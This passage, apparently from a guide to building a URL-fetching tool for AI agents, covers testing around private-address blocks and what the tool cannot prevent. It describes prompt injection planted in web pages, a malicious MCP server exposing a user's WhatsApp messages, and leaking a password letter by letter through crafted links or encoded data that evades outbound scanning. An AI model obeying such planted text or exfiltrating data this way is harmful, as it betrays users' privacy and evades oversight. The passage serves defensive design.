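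Test servers usually run on the developer's own machine, at an address that `fetch_url` refuses. Tests can replace `look_up` and the network connection with fakes to get around this. A setting that permits private addresses would also work, but someone may eventually turn it on in production.

The tests have to run on every operating system the tool supports and include its fallback code. The program cyclonedx-npm, which lists a JavaScript project's components, had a fallback that built a shell command from one of its options. Only Windows users could reach that fallback, according to GCVE, so tests on Linux would never have run it.

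### What the finished tool cannot prevent

`fetch_url` returns whatever a public page contains, including text that an attacker wrote for the model. NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next stage, limiting its length, searching it for forbidden keywords and checking it for prompt injection. It also acknowledges that text can look benign and still carry hidden instructions. `extract_text` can remove text hidden from human readers, but visible text can also influence a model, and many legitimate pages include instructions to run a command or open a link.

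CISA (2026) and agencies in four allied countries published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance recommends putting filters between the user and the AI. A filter there would miss an instruction in a web page, which reaches the model through the tool. The summary also advises giving agents only the privileges they need, which is more useful here because a planted instruction can do only what the model's other tools allow. CodeGuard suggests that tools with serious effects first produce a draft and act only after confirmation.

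The tool also can't detect private data that a model has put into a URL, because `check_url` finds an ordinary query and `choose_address` finds a public server. NSA describes a similar leak in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server alongside a legitimate one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages.

The NSA suggests using software that scans outgoing traffic for sensitive data. With HTTPS, this software can read little more than the hostname unless the company decrypts the traffic. A model can also encode the data so that a search for a customer's name finds nothing.

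A stricter rule would let the model fetch only addresses that the user typed or that appeared in full in an earlier result. The model then couldn't build an address that contains a secret. The host application has to enforce this rule because the MCP server doesn't see the conversation. The model would also lose the ability to build a search URL or go to page 7 of a list. An attacker could still steal a password slowly by publishing a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions to open the links in the order that spells the password.
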